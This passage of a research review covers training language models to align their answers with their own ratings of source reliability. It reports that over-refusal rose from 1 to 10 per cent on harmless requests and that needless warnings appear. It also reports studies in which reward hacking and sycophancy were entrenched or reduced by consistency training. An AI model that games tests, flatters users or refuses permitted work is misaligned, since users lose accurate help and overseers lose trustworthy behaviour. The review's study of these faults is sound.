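A later method by some of the same researchers moves only the answers towards the judgements and gives better results. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that a generator's probabilities partly reflect how common a phrase is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but a model will usually write the more common term. They therefore subtract the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt asks for a wrong one:

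adjusted score = log P(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log P(answer, when asked for an incorrect one)

Training then makes the adjusted scores rank answers the way the validator does. On programming problems, this raised the correlation between generator and validator in Gemma 4 31B from 22.4 to 76.3. The generator's AUROC for ranking correct programs above incorrect ones rose from 72.9 to 94.2, and the validator's accuracy also improved. A correction that uses the answer's probability without the question needs less compute and worked better on a test of following instructions.

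Training on sources would need a similar correction. A model's training text probably contains more figures stated without comment than figures given with a warning about a supplement seller. A method that compared the raw probabilities of the two wordings could treat the higher probability of the plain statement as a judgement that the seller is reliable, when it may only reflect how common that wording is.

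These results have two limits as a guide to sources. The training did not rely on the model's judgements alone, because it also used some answers whose correctness was known. The researchers measured how the model ranked fixed sets of answers, and did not show an improvement in the answer it would write first, which is the only one a search assistant's users see.

According to the earlier RankAlign paper, whether to adjust a model's answers or its ratings depends partly on which are more accurate. For famous news outlets, models' ratings agree closely with experts', so it makes sense to change the answers to match the ratings. For thousands of lesser-known sites, the agreement is much weaker, and making answers follow ratings could do harm.

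### Wrong ratings and existing bad habits

If a model's ratings of sources are wrong, training it to follow them can make it misuse sources more, as in the previous section's example of a model that rated only 20 of 100 unreliable sources correctly. Yang and Menczer found political bias in most models' ratings, and this training could spread that bias from what a model says about outlets to which facts it reports.

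A developer could train only on sources where the model's ratings agree with several expert lists. That would keep wrong ratings out of the training data, but a model that learned a general habit of following its ratings would follow the wrong ones too. The ratings therefore need to improve first, and the position paper's discussion of calibration suggests how. Calibration training scores the model's stated probabilities against how often it is right, which requires outside evidence of the truth. For sources, the developer could check a sample of each site's statistics against official records and train the model's ratings on the results. Only after that would it hold the ratings fixed and train the model's answers to follow them.

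A correct rating of a source can go out of date. A model that has learned to consult its ratings should change its answers when a rating changes, while one that has only learned to distrust certain names will not. The developer could test which of these the training has taught by telling the model that a site has new owners and now publishes corrections, then measuring whether the model both rates the site higher and relies on it more.

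Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. They applied seven methods, some of which trained a model on its own most confident or self-revised answers, while others trained it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue.

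The results depended on the fault. Reward hacking, in which a model games its tests, became rarer in 63 per cent of runs, and broad misbehaviour caused by narrow harmful training became rarer in 72 per cent. But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, became rarer in only 25 per cent. The two methods based on misleading cues raised the rate of sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points on average, although such methods are partly meant to reduce it.

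The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Africa and Mani explain that these models often did so even without the cue, so training copied the fault. Earlier work had applied the same methods to models that usually behaved well, which reinforced their good behaviour. The starting model mattered here too, as sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed (−0.2 points) in versions further trained to follow instructions. A developer working on a finished chatbot may therefore face less risk from this fault.

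None of the seven methods compared a model's stated policy with its behaviour, so the study does not show that Self-CTRL would have the same effect, but it shows that agreement is a poor goal when the shared answer is wrong. A model that copies any figure it reads will probably copy the seller's 31 per cent however the user words the question. Rewarding those answers for agreeing would reinforce the copying, while scoring each one on whether it fits a low rating of the seller's reliability would discourage it.

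That protection fails if the rating is sycophantic. A model might rate the seller more highly for a user who says they buy its tablets. The developer should collect ratings in neutral prompts and include users with different opinions of the seller in the training tasks. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

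### Too much caution and too little transfer

A model can satisfy many consistency tests by refusing to commit itself. Pres, Ruis and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward for engaging with requests unless the stated rule called for a refusal, and by continuing ordinary training on following instructions. Behaviour training still raised the refusal rate on 300 harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent.

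The source score in the table above discourages such caution, because a model that abstains on a source it rates at 90 per cent gets 0 when it could get 0.70. The score has this effect only if the training includes enough reliable sources, and the developer still has to check the result. If the trained model also attached warnings to one in ten figures from the national health survey, users might learn to ignore its warnings about the seller.

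Gains may also stay close to the training examples, though there is some evidence of wider effects. Llama's consistency scores rose for two categories of request left out of its training, and the effect of Schuster and colleagues' training extended to new types of source. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that training against one fault sometimes reduced another. But this depended on which part of the model's processing the training made consistent, and some versions made one of the faults worse.

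Search agents would be a harder test than any of these, because they make many choices before they write an answer. Training that scores only the final wording might teach an agent to add a warning while it still opens content farms and skips better pages. A developer could also use the same ratings to reward the agent for the pages it opens. The agent would still need to be able to open a poor page for a good reason, such as finding the original source of a figure. Operators of unreliable sites may also write pages to get around the training, and Pres, Ruis and colleagues did not test their method on deliberately misleading inputs.

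A trial on sources would need a control that separates better use of ratings from general caution. Pres, Ruis and colleagues' control without rules did about as well as behaviour training on one test. Africa and Mani found that training models on their own most likely answers, with no consistency check, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. The developer could train a second copy of the model on the same pages with the ratings shuffled among the sites. If both copies misused unreliable sources at the same low rate, the real ratings would have added little. If the method worked as intended, only the copy trained on the real ratings would rely less on a page when its label changed from the national health survey to the supplement seller, and more when the label changed back.
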